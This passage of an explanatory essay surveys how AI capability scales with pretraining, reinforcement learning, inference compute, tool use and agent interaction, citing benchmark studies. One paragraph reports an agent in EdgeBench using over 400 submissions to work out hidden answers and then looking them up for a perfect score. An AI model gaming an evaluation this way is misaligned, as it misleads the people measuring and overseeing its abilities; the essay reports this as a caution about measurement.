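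Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL creates new skills by combining old ones. Later results suggest that this depends on the training data. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught models to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, but only if SFT had included chains of two. Models that had learned only the individual steps did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required both. Developers can avoid this problem by training directly on combined tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that this also improves the individual skills.

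The chess experiments give a more detailed view because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves more likely when they were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves with a probability below 5 percent into the top three. But on these puzzles it also more often made the most likely wrong move even more likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

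These results can be reconciled with both sides of the dispute. A single move with a 3 percent probability appears at least once in 128 attempts about 98 percent of the time, so Yue and colleagues would count it as within the model's reach. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of finding the whole solution in one attempt is about 1 in 37,000. By making each move likely, RL lets the model find a solution it would otherwise almost never have produced. The mistakes that RL reinforced help explain why pass@16 barely improved, and sometimes fell, for the larger chess models while pass@1 kept rising. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL.

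### When the two stages overlap

RL can begin before pretraining ends, although it usually begins afterward. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL on copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on school mathematics problems from about 2 to 18 percent, but some runs from this point failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

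Early RL worked less well on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on the original text instead raised scores before and after RL, but did not increase the gain from RL. Similarly, the slope of the chess law depends more on training text than on model size. But the added math-rich text was also chosen for the task, so its content may matter more than its quantity.

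Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the dispute over pass@k. When they applied RL directly to a pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they applied SFT first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They attribute the narrowing to SFT, during which the model had already seen solutions to the same problems. SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues still found narrowing in mathematics experiments on base models without SFT. The two teams used different models, and k = 32 may be too small to show a narrowing that sometimes appears only at hundreds of attempts.

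A developer can also run RL on pretraining text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLPT, in which the model reasons about the text to predict a hidden sentence. A second model compares the prediction with the real sentence and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches. The task is close to ordinary pretraining, but the model learns from its own attempts, as in RL.

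RLPT raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 31.3 to 39.4 percent. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, pass@1 rose from 20.6 to 27.2 percent. Adding ordinary RL after RLPT raised pass@1 to 29.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for ordinary RL alone. Li and colleagues report that scores rose predictably with the number of training tokens.

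If this holds at larger scale, developers could use ordinary text for RL instead of building an environment for every task. But RLPT still needs a pretrained model, a round of SFT and a reliable judge, and the mathematics results relied on selected questions and answers. RLPT also uses more compute, because the model makes eight attempts at each sentence, each up to 8,192 tokens long, whereas ordinary pretraining processes the sentence once. The reported gains are over the same model before RLPT, so they do not show that RLPT beats using the same compute for more pretraining.

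### What this means for counting two axes

Pretraining and RL still pass the independence test, but neither has a fixed return. An invented formula shows the problem, with P for pretraining compute and Q for RL compute, both relative to a baseline:

score = 10·log₁₀(P) + 4·log₁₀(Q) + 2·log₁₀(P)·log₁₀(Q)

Ten times the RL compute adds 4 points with the baseline amount of pretraining and 6 points with ten times that amount. A developer who increases both tenfold gains 16 points, of which 10 come from pretraining alone, 4 from RL alone and 2 from the combination. The last 2 points require both increases and can't be assigned to one stage, so any claim about RL's share of progress depends partly on how its author divides them.

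The case for separating pretraining and RL is stronger than the case for separating model size and training text, because RL depends on pretraining more than pretraining depends on RL. Pretraining keeps lowering the loss without any RL, but RL on language models needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, or at least earns partial credit. RL also requires its own environments and checkers, although RLPT could reduce that need. Counting pretraining and RL as two axes is reasonable as long as RL curves are understood to depend on the pretrained model too. A developer who tests RL on a weakly pretrained model may badly underestimate how much the same training would improve a stronger one.

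## Compute spent on each task

Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, so any improvement has to come from how the model works on the task. A user can let the model reason for longer, make many separate attempts, or review its own work.

### Context, batch and turn

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to spend more compute on a task: context, batch and turn scaling. Context scaling raises the limit on the length of one response. Batch scaling generates several responses independently, then picks one by a vote, a score or a judge. Turn scaling repeatedly shows the model its previous solution and asks for a better one.

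They tested each option with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts marked the reasoning as well as the final answer. The context limit ranged from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the batch size from 1 to 30 responses, and the number of turns from 1 to 10. Accuracy rose at first in all three cases and then levelled off, and voting became less accurate beyond 15 responses.

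Combining the options worked better. In each of three turns, the model wrote five solutions and chose the best. It then received that solution and a randomly chosen weaker one as input to the next turn. The table covers five trials on each of five IMO problems. It omits the sixth problem, which asks only for a proof and so has no final answer to vote on.

| Method | Successful trials out of 25 | Share |
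|---|---|---|
| One response | 8 | 32% |
| Vote among 15 responses | 12 | 48% |
| Repeated revision | 14 | 56% |
| Batches and turns combined, with the model as judge | 16 | 64% |
| Batches and turns combined, with a human judge | 18 | 72% |

The vote and the two combined methods had the same token budget. With so few trials, a difference of two successes could easily be chance, although the vote and the combined methods ranked in the same order on physics olympiad problems. The experiments may also understate the benefit of batch scaling, because Yu and colleagues set the model to choose its tokens almost deterministically. This makes the responses similar, and a batch is only useful if its responses differ.

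### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows pass@k for three invented problems.

| Attempts (k) | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
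| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

For any one problem, most of the gain comes within a fairly narrow range of k. That range differs from problem to problem, so the average across problems keeps rising, by 21 to 33 points with every tenfold increase in k. This may be one reason benchmark scores often rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

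The formula has to be applied to each problem before the results are averaged. Applying it to the three problems' average p of 3.7 percent gives 98 percent for 100 attempts, far above the true 58 percent. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by modelling how much p varies between problems.

All of these figures assume that someone can tell which attempt is correct. For the problem with p = 1 percent, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a correct answer, but a user who picks one at random is still right only 1 percent of the time. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones, it accepts about five wrong answers for each correct one, so a user who picks an accepted answer is right about 17 percent of the time. Making 1,000 attempts instead of 100 does not change that percentage,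 so beyond a certain point only a better checker helps.

Yu and colleagues measured this gap on five programming problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. One response per problem earned 77 points in total. Having Gemini select the best response from a batch raised the total to 93, while selecting with the official tests raised it to 185. The batches usually contained better programs, but Gemini could not identify them.

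Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. On the third IMO problem, Gemini gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the correct answer, 4, so larger batches made the result worse. If a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent, a vote among 5 responses is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 15 is right 21 percent of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, a vote among 15 is right 79 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on problems it already tends to get right and less reliable on the others.

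### OpenAI's o1 chart

Game-playing programs benefited from compute spent at inference long before language models did. The slides from Stanford CS224R give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played far better when it could search through possible moves before choosing one. The next question in the slides is whether language models have a similarly general method.

The claim that spending more compute on each task improves AI capability goes back mainly to a chart that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Its two panels plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left panel varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the right panel varies the compute used for answering. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* recounts, reports of trouble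 with larger pretraining runs came out soon afterwards, which made inference scaling look like a successor to pretraining scaling. The blog post *Scaling inference* soon described the result as "a new scaling paradigm".

Ord compared the slopes of the two panels, each of which covers a 100-fold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 percent with RL and from about 20 to 80 percent with inference. He reads the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or a factor of 10,000 where inference needs 100. The rounded percentages would give a factor of about 4,000, so the 10,000 figure is approximate.

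Some later results are consistent with it. On another version of the AIME, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. On some benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several OpenAI models also gained about 60 points with 100 times the inference compute. Ord acknowledges that scores level off sooner or rise more slowly for other combinations of model and benchmark.

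The RL panel may also include some gains from inference, because models tend to write longer answers as RL training continues. If so, the slope for RL alone is even lower than Ord estimates.

Scaling RL can be cheaper than scaling inference, even though inference has the steeper slope. In one of Ord's examples, a developer increases RL from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute, which adds about 9 percent to the total cost of training. Getting the same gain from inference would take about three times as many tokens in every answer. For a company with millions of users, the extra RL clearly costs less, at least while the RL budget is that small.

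### Whether inference depends on RL

One objection to counting inference as an axis is that RL made the gains from longer reasoning possible. Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But RL had also taught it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and these gave a much larger gain. Telling the older model to think for longer would not have achieved the same result.

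The objection holds for chains of thought but not for repeated attempts. Roberts and colleagues found large gains from repeated sampling in small models that had never gone through RL, and the base models that Yue and colleagues tested overtook their RL versions when given enough attempts. Depending on an earlier stage also doesn't by itself disqualify an axis, since RL depends on pretraining.

A more serious version of the objection is that a model may only be able to use chains of thought as long as those it wrote during RL. If so, every extension of inference would require another round of training on longer chains, and inference and RL training would have to grow together, as parameters and training text do.

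### Compute extrapolation

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes improvement up to the amount of compute per task used in training from improvement beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If the longest chains of thought in training had 100,000 tokens, only a model capable of compute extrapolation would keep improving as its chains grew to a million tokens.

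Tillman draws the line at the 99th percentile of training compute, which is the amount per task, N, such that 99 percent of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. If the line were set by the longest chain in training, one unusual task could move it. Suppose a developer trains on ten million tasks at 10^17 FLOP each and a single task at 10^21. The model will have learned very little from that one task, which used only 0.1 percent of the compute. In this example, N is 10^17 FLOP.

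He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain expected from extending the curve fitted below N. If f(C) is the score that this curve predicts for compute C, the slope is the number p for which

actual score = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

An invented model shows how the two numbers work:

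| Compute per task | Score predicted by the curve | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 60 | 60 | Not defined |
| 10N | 70 | 68 | 0.8 |
| 100N | 80 | 72 | 0.6 |
| 1,000N | 90 | 72 | 0.4 |

This model has a ceiling of 100. Its slope keeps falling after that, because the curve goes on rising and the model does not.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to come more easily in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress. He also suspects that in many cases the ceiling is a thousand to a million times N, or that there is none. This is hard to check because developers do not publish how much compute their training tasks used. An outsider who sees a model improve up to 50 million tokens cannot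 tell whether it is extrapolating or was trained on tasks of that length.

### Results at different token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far the gains extend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times. When a session's text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary so it could keep working beyond its normal limit.

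For each benchmark, they compared results at the token budget evaluators typically allow with results at a larger one. Because some budgets increased much more than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
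| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible only because the budget barely increased. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

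McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a model can search, use tools and check its own work, as in cybersecurity, where it can test whether an attack succeeds. In the UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each task allowed up to 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving at that limit. A longer simulated attack called The Last Ones allowed 100 million, and two of the five models tested on it levelled off before the limit. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the models solved about 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks only when they used more than 10 million tokens.

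On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the evaluators told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one on HealthBench, but tended to keep a correct answer on SWE-Bench Pro.

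Another test compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, again counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs scored 61 percent and the long run 42 percent. On FrontierMath the short runs were only 3 points ahead, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. A hard mathematics problem may need several million tokens before an attempt makes progress, and ten short runs can all stop before that point. Splitting the budget helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, probably because they make better use of a long run.

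### Larger tasks and performance curves

A model may use more tokens than its predecessor simply because it does larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs: models now do work that would have taken a person longer and cost more, and they spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second is inference scaling in the sense of the o1 chart.

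AISI found that the compute a task requires rises with the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder reports roughly thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A task that takes a person sixty times as long therefore needs about a thousand times as many tokens. A fixed token budget will cut off the longest tasks first, which will make the model look less capable than it is.

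Plotting performance against compute, as Brown recommends, would make such cut-offs visible. He argues that performance increasingly depends on inference compute, so single scores hide trends in capability and safety. He also wants developers' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. A single score can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 50 at the standard compute budget and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while model B starts at 40 and gains 15. A leads by 10 points at the standard budget, the two are equal at 10 times that budget, and B leads by 10 points at 100 times.

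The best way to summarise a curve of score against spending depends on its shape. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes two common shapes. In log-linear scaling, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. In a power law, it multiplies the score by the same factor, and evaluators can report the law's exponent, called the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.3, for example, means that ten times the spending roughly doubles the score. METR also sees some reason to believe that new models make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

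### Trading model size for inference

Extra inference can make up for a weaker model, so developers can choose between training a better model and running a worse one for longer. In one of the first careful comparisons, published in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model with extra inference could beat a larger model in some settings, though users had to wait longer.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude more) to do as well.

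Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and its users will spend $1 million on running it. A developer could instead train a smaller model for $10 million and spend 25 times as much on inference, or $25 million, which would save about two thirds of the total. If running the larger model would cost $20 million, the smaller one would need $500 million of inference, and the larger model would be far cheaper overall. The two options cost the same when running the larger model costs just under $4 million.

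Inference compute can substitute for training compute only until more inference stops improving performance. MIRI finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. It also finds that larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

Snell and colleagues started from models that already existed. Roberts and colleagues ask how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem, and extend the formula for pretraining loss with a term for the number of attempts, k:

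L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L now measures failure on a task across all k attempts, and G and γ are further fitted constants. Training takes 6ND FLOP, and inference takes 2Nk FLOP per token of answer length. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters and found that the best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and trained on much more text. Two models with the same training and inference budgets illustrate this on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage:

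| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 million | About 20 | 2 | 27.3% |
| 37 million | About 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |

Small, heavily trained models also performed best on the other seven tasks, and they still did after supervised fine-tuning, which Roberts and colleagues tried on three tasks. The formula, fitted only to models trained in the usual way, predicted the heavily trained models' results with an error of about 3 percent.

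This is good evidence that developers should plan pretraining and inference together, but it probably overstates how small a practical model should be. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, which favours many weak attempts over one strong one. The tasks also need only short answers. On work that takes a long series of correct steps, a very small model may have almost no chance of succeeding on any attempt, and MIRI's results suggest that larger models have the advantage there. Training the small model also took about 12 times as much text, which would be a problem at the largest scales.

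### Inference as a separate axis

Inference compute can be scaled largely independently of the other dimensions. Anyone can run the same model with a hundred times the tokens, and AISI's tests covered several orders of magnitude without retraining. For chains of thought, this independence may end soon after the lengths used in training, depending on compute extrapolation. Repeated attempts are not limited by training length, but they require a way to recognise a correct answer.

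Returns to compute spent on each task are less predictable than returns to pretraining compute. The chance that repeated attempts include a success follows from a simple formula, and many scores rise linearly with the logarithm of tokens for a while. But scores on AISI's benchmarks level off at very different points, so a developer cannot use the curve for mathematics to predict the curve for medicine. Where scores level off also depends on the model, the feedback and how the budget is divided.

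At an equal budget, the choice between spending on inference and spending on training depends mostly on how often people will use the model. Inference can easily be the better investment for a few valuable problems, as in the example with $1 million of use. For a model with a mass audience, more training is usually better because the developer pays for it only once.

Inference is also limited by the cost of every query and the wait for long chains of thought or repeated revision. Independent attempts avoid most of the wait because they can run in parallel, but the hard part is then checking which attempt is right.

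## Tool use and the software around the model

A language model can only write text. It can search the web or run a program because other software reads what it writes, carries out the request and returns the result.

People have classified tool use as a one-off gain from having access to a tool, a form of inference compute, a skill that training produces, or a separate dimension of scaling, measured by how often an agent interacts with its environment. Interaction counts as a separate dimension only if performance rises with more interactions while the number of tokens stays fixed.

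### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks for 48,371 × 9,264 and the model has access to Python, a programming language.

1. The scaffold puts a description of the tool into the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes.
2. The model writes a request in an agreed format. The request names the tool and contains the code to run.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the code.
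4. The scaffold adds the output, 448,108,944, to the context.
5. The model continues predicting tokens, now with the correct number in its context.

After reading the result, the model can answer the user or make another request. In a common design called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it gives an answer.

Each tool result makes the context longer, and the model takes the whole context as input at every later step. If an agent makes 20 calls and each returns 5,000 tokens, the context grows to 100,000 tokens, but the requests total more than a million input tokens. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed.

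### What tools supply that longer reasoning cannot

Some questions depend on facts that are not in the model's training data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, give the example of asking which buyer at the 2025 Paris Air Show placed as many firm orders as options. The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each. A model trained before the show cannot work this out by reasoning for longer, but it may be able to find the answer with only a few searches.

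Tools also provide feedback. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026), a ByteDance study of agents on day-long tasks, includes a test in which an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. The agent submitted 224 versions over 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. But the judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its reconstruction of the source's motion was weak. It worked on that part for about an hour and raised the score there from 64 to 89. The agent could not have learned which part the judge would mark down by thinking longer before its first submission.

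A model can do exact calculations in writing as well as by running code. Theoretical work on transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, has shown that a model can in principle carry out any step-by-step computation if it can write an unlimited chain of thought and makes no mistakes. Under these conditions, running code does not expand the range of computations the model can carry out.

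In practice, code lets a model reach answers that it could not reach by writing out the steps within any realistic token budget, as long as it writes the right program. Suppose a problem takes a billion additions, and the model writes each one in ten tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would use about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, whereas a short program would need about 10^9. The model would also make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing even 100,000 steps without an error.

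### The same model with and without tools

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two Gemini models with and without web tools. One tool searched the web and the other opened pages, with a limit of 100 calls each. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find online, BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart, and HLE-Search contains the questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require a search. BATS is a more elaborate scaffold that plans its searches and checks its answers.

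| Model | Benchmark | No tools | Tools with ReAct | Tools with BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp | 2.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowseComp-ZH | 23.9% | 26.5% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HLE-Search | 2.8% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp | 6.3% | 12.6% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BrowseComp-ZH | 27.8% | 31.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE-Search | 8.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |

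With ReAct, tools raised scores by about 3 to 12 points. On BrowseComp and HLE-Search, Flash with tools beat Pro without them, so web access helped more than using a stronger model.

A model that reads search results also processes more tokens, so these gains do not come from access alone. The size of the gain also depends on the scaffold. On BrowseComp, BATS gave Pro about three times the gain that ReAct did, with the same tools and the same limits. Deep Research, which OpenAI trained for this kind of work, scored 51.5 percent. It uses a different model, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, simply connecting a model to the web leaves a lot of its potential unused.

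### More calls and more tokens

If tool calls are a form of inference compute, an agent's performance should improve and then level off as it is allowed more of them. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the limit on calls to each tool. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, with the average number of calls and average cost per question.

| Scaffold | Limit per tool | Calls made | Cost | Accuracy |
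|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 8.5 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| ReAct | 30 | 15.1 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| ReAct | 100 | 15.6 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 9.6 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

The agent made less than twice as many tool calls when its limit was ten times as high. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Budget Tracker adds a short message after each result, giving the number of calls used and remaining. With this message, the agent did about as well with a limit of 10 calls as it had without the message at a limit of 100, and it cost 31 percent less. It also kept improving at higher limits, where the ordinary agent levelled off.

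Raising the limit on tool calls helps only if the agent makes the extra calls and uses them well, so an experimenter who only raises the limit may wrongly conclude that more interaction doesn't help.

This experiment did not hold tokens fixed. When ReAct's tool-call limit rose from 10 to 100, its calls increased by a factor of 1.8 and its cost by a factor of 1.9. Liu and colleagues point out that calls and tokens are coupled, and combine them into a single monetary cost. At equal cost, BATS did better than a vote among independent runs. That comparison helps in choosing a scaffold, but it doesn't separate the benefit of interacting from the benefit of processing more text.

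To isolate the effect of tool calls, an experimenter could give an agent 100,000 tokens per task and vary only the number of calls. If each result takes up 2,000 tokens, 5 calls leave 90,000 for thinking and everything else, while 40 calls leave 20,000. Accuracy would probably rise at first, as the agent found more information, and then fall as too few tokens were left to think about it. If so, developers would have to balance thinking and tool calls within one token budget, much as they balance model size and training text within one compute budget in pretraining.

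### Learning to use tools

A model has to learn when to call a tool, what input to give it and how to use the output. Lambert attributes this skill almost entirely to RL with verifiable rewards, but models can also learn it from training that looks much more like pretraining.

Su and colleagues argue that training introduces tool use too late, because a model then has to learn how agents behave and imitate expert examples at the same time during post-training. To build AgentFounder, they continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 300 billion tokens, largely of agent data. They then fine-tuned it on general instructions and complete agent sessions.

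Su and colleagues created most of the new agent data without running any tools, because millions of real searches would have cost too much. For each question, a language model wrote a plan and the first tool call it would make. A second model judged whether the plan was likely to find the facts needed, and they discarded the plans that failed this check.

In an extra training stage, AgentFounder learned to use tools by predicting text, without making any tool calls. It scored 39.9 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 12.0 percent for WebSailor, an earlier open agent without this stage. The two agents differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the extra stage. Better evidence is that AgentFounder's average score across benchmarks rose steadily as Su and colleagues added training data.

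*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) studies how models learn to use code during RL. Its experiments give base models a Python environment and reward correct answers to mathematics problems, without first teaching them to use code. The models begin to write and run code, and they do so more as training continues. The scaling law in the title is about increasing the amount of RL. The number of code calls rises as a result of that training, so this pattern doesn't show what would happen if someone changed only the number of calls.

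### Interaction as a separate axis

*Thinking vs. Doing* makes the most direct case for treating the number of steps as a separate axis, complementary to the compute used at each step. It also introduces TTI, an RL method that adjusts the length of the agent's sessions as training proceeds. The resulting agents have had both more training and practice at longer sessions, so their gains do not come from interaction alone. A longer session also normally contains more tokens, so raising the step limit does not separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more tokens.

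*MiroThinker* (2025), which describes an open research agent, lists "interactive scaling" as a third dimension alongside model size and context length. The agent scored 47.1 percent on BrowseComp and 81.9 percent on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Liu and colleagues agree that more interaction helped MiroThinker, but say many of its calls were redundant or inefficient.

By March 2026, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reported that a later agent from the same project scored 88.2 percent on BrowseComp and 88.5 percent on GAIA. This is a large improvement in four months, but it came from a new model and a new method that emphasises verification, so the scores do not show how much each additional interaction contributed.

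### EdgeBench's claimed law

EdgeBench has the most data on long sessions. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and human experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task. An agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or diagnostics.

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on each task and fitted this formula to each model's average score:

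S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t), the best score reached within t hours, follows the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for RL, with a starting score of zero and hours of work in place of GPU-hours. S_max is again the ceiling, t_mid the midpoint and β the steepness. With a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a steepness of 0.97, the curve closely matches the published scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The last two rows extend the curve beyond those data.

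| Hours | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | – | 53.0 |
| 48 | – | 54.0 |

Opus 4.8 reached about three quarters of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. If the trend continues, extending the session from 12 to 24 hours would add less than 2 points.

The formula accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in the average scores. A close fit is easier to achieve with these data because a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps and plateaus of individual runs. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the chosen formula and 0.717 for a straight line on a logarithmic time scale.

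Zhu and colleagues accept that the data cannot distinguish between some of these curves. They prefer theirs because it follows from a theory of how agents make progress, in which each success makes others easier to reach. For example, once a program runs, the agent can start to debug it. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, x grows at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) with respect to the logarithm of time. Growth is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The theory assumes, among other things, that tasks have no serious bottlenecks and that the agent learns at a similar speed on most of them. Zhu and colleagues say the law may fail when these assumptions don't hold.

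The formula predicts later results over a short range. With data from only the first 6.5 hours, it forecast scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point. It also fitted 72-hour runs, although these covered only 18 tasks and two models.

The bigger problem with counting interaction as an axis is that t measures elapsed time, which includes thinking, reading, calling tools and waiting for them to finish. A faster server would shift the whole curve to the left without changing what the agent does. Service interruptions affected GPT-5.4 in the second half of its runs, which may be why its scores departed from the forecast. Opus 4.8 scored highest but submitted less often than GPT-5.5, so the number of submissions doesn't explain the ranking either.

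Another experiment comes closer to isolating the value of interaction. Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 points, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. This is good evidence that the agent used what it had learned, rather than just having more chances to get lucky. But the experiment equalised time but not tokens, and a continuous run has a longer history to reread.

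The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite on Humanity's Last Exam, where ten short runs beat one long one, probably because an exam question gives an agent much less to learn from than a program it can run and test. How much a long session helps therefore depends on the feedback the agent gets during it.

More feedback also gives an agent more chances to cheat. While developing EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues found that one agent had used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics problem. It then looked them up to get a perfect score of 1, while the best real physics model they saw scored 0.165. They changed or removed the affected tasks, but any curve of score against interaction could partly reflect this kind of cheating.

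In EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each model gained in its first two hours on 18 tasks. Newer models gained more, and the reported doubling in learning speed is between generations of models. A press article, *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026), said that agents can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments, but Zhu and colleagues did not find that an agent learns twice as fast after three months of work.

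### One model on two harnesses

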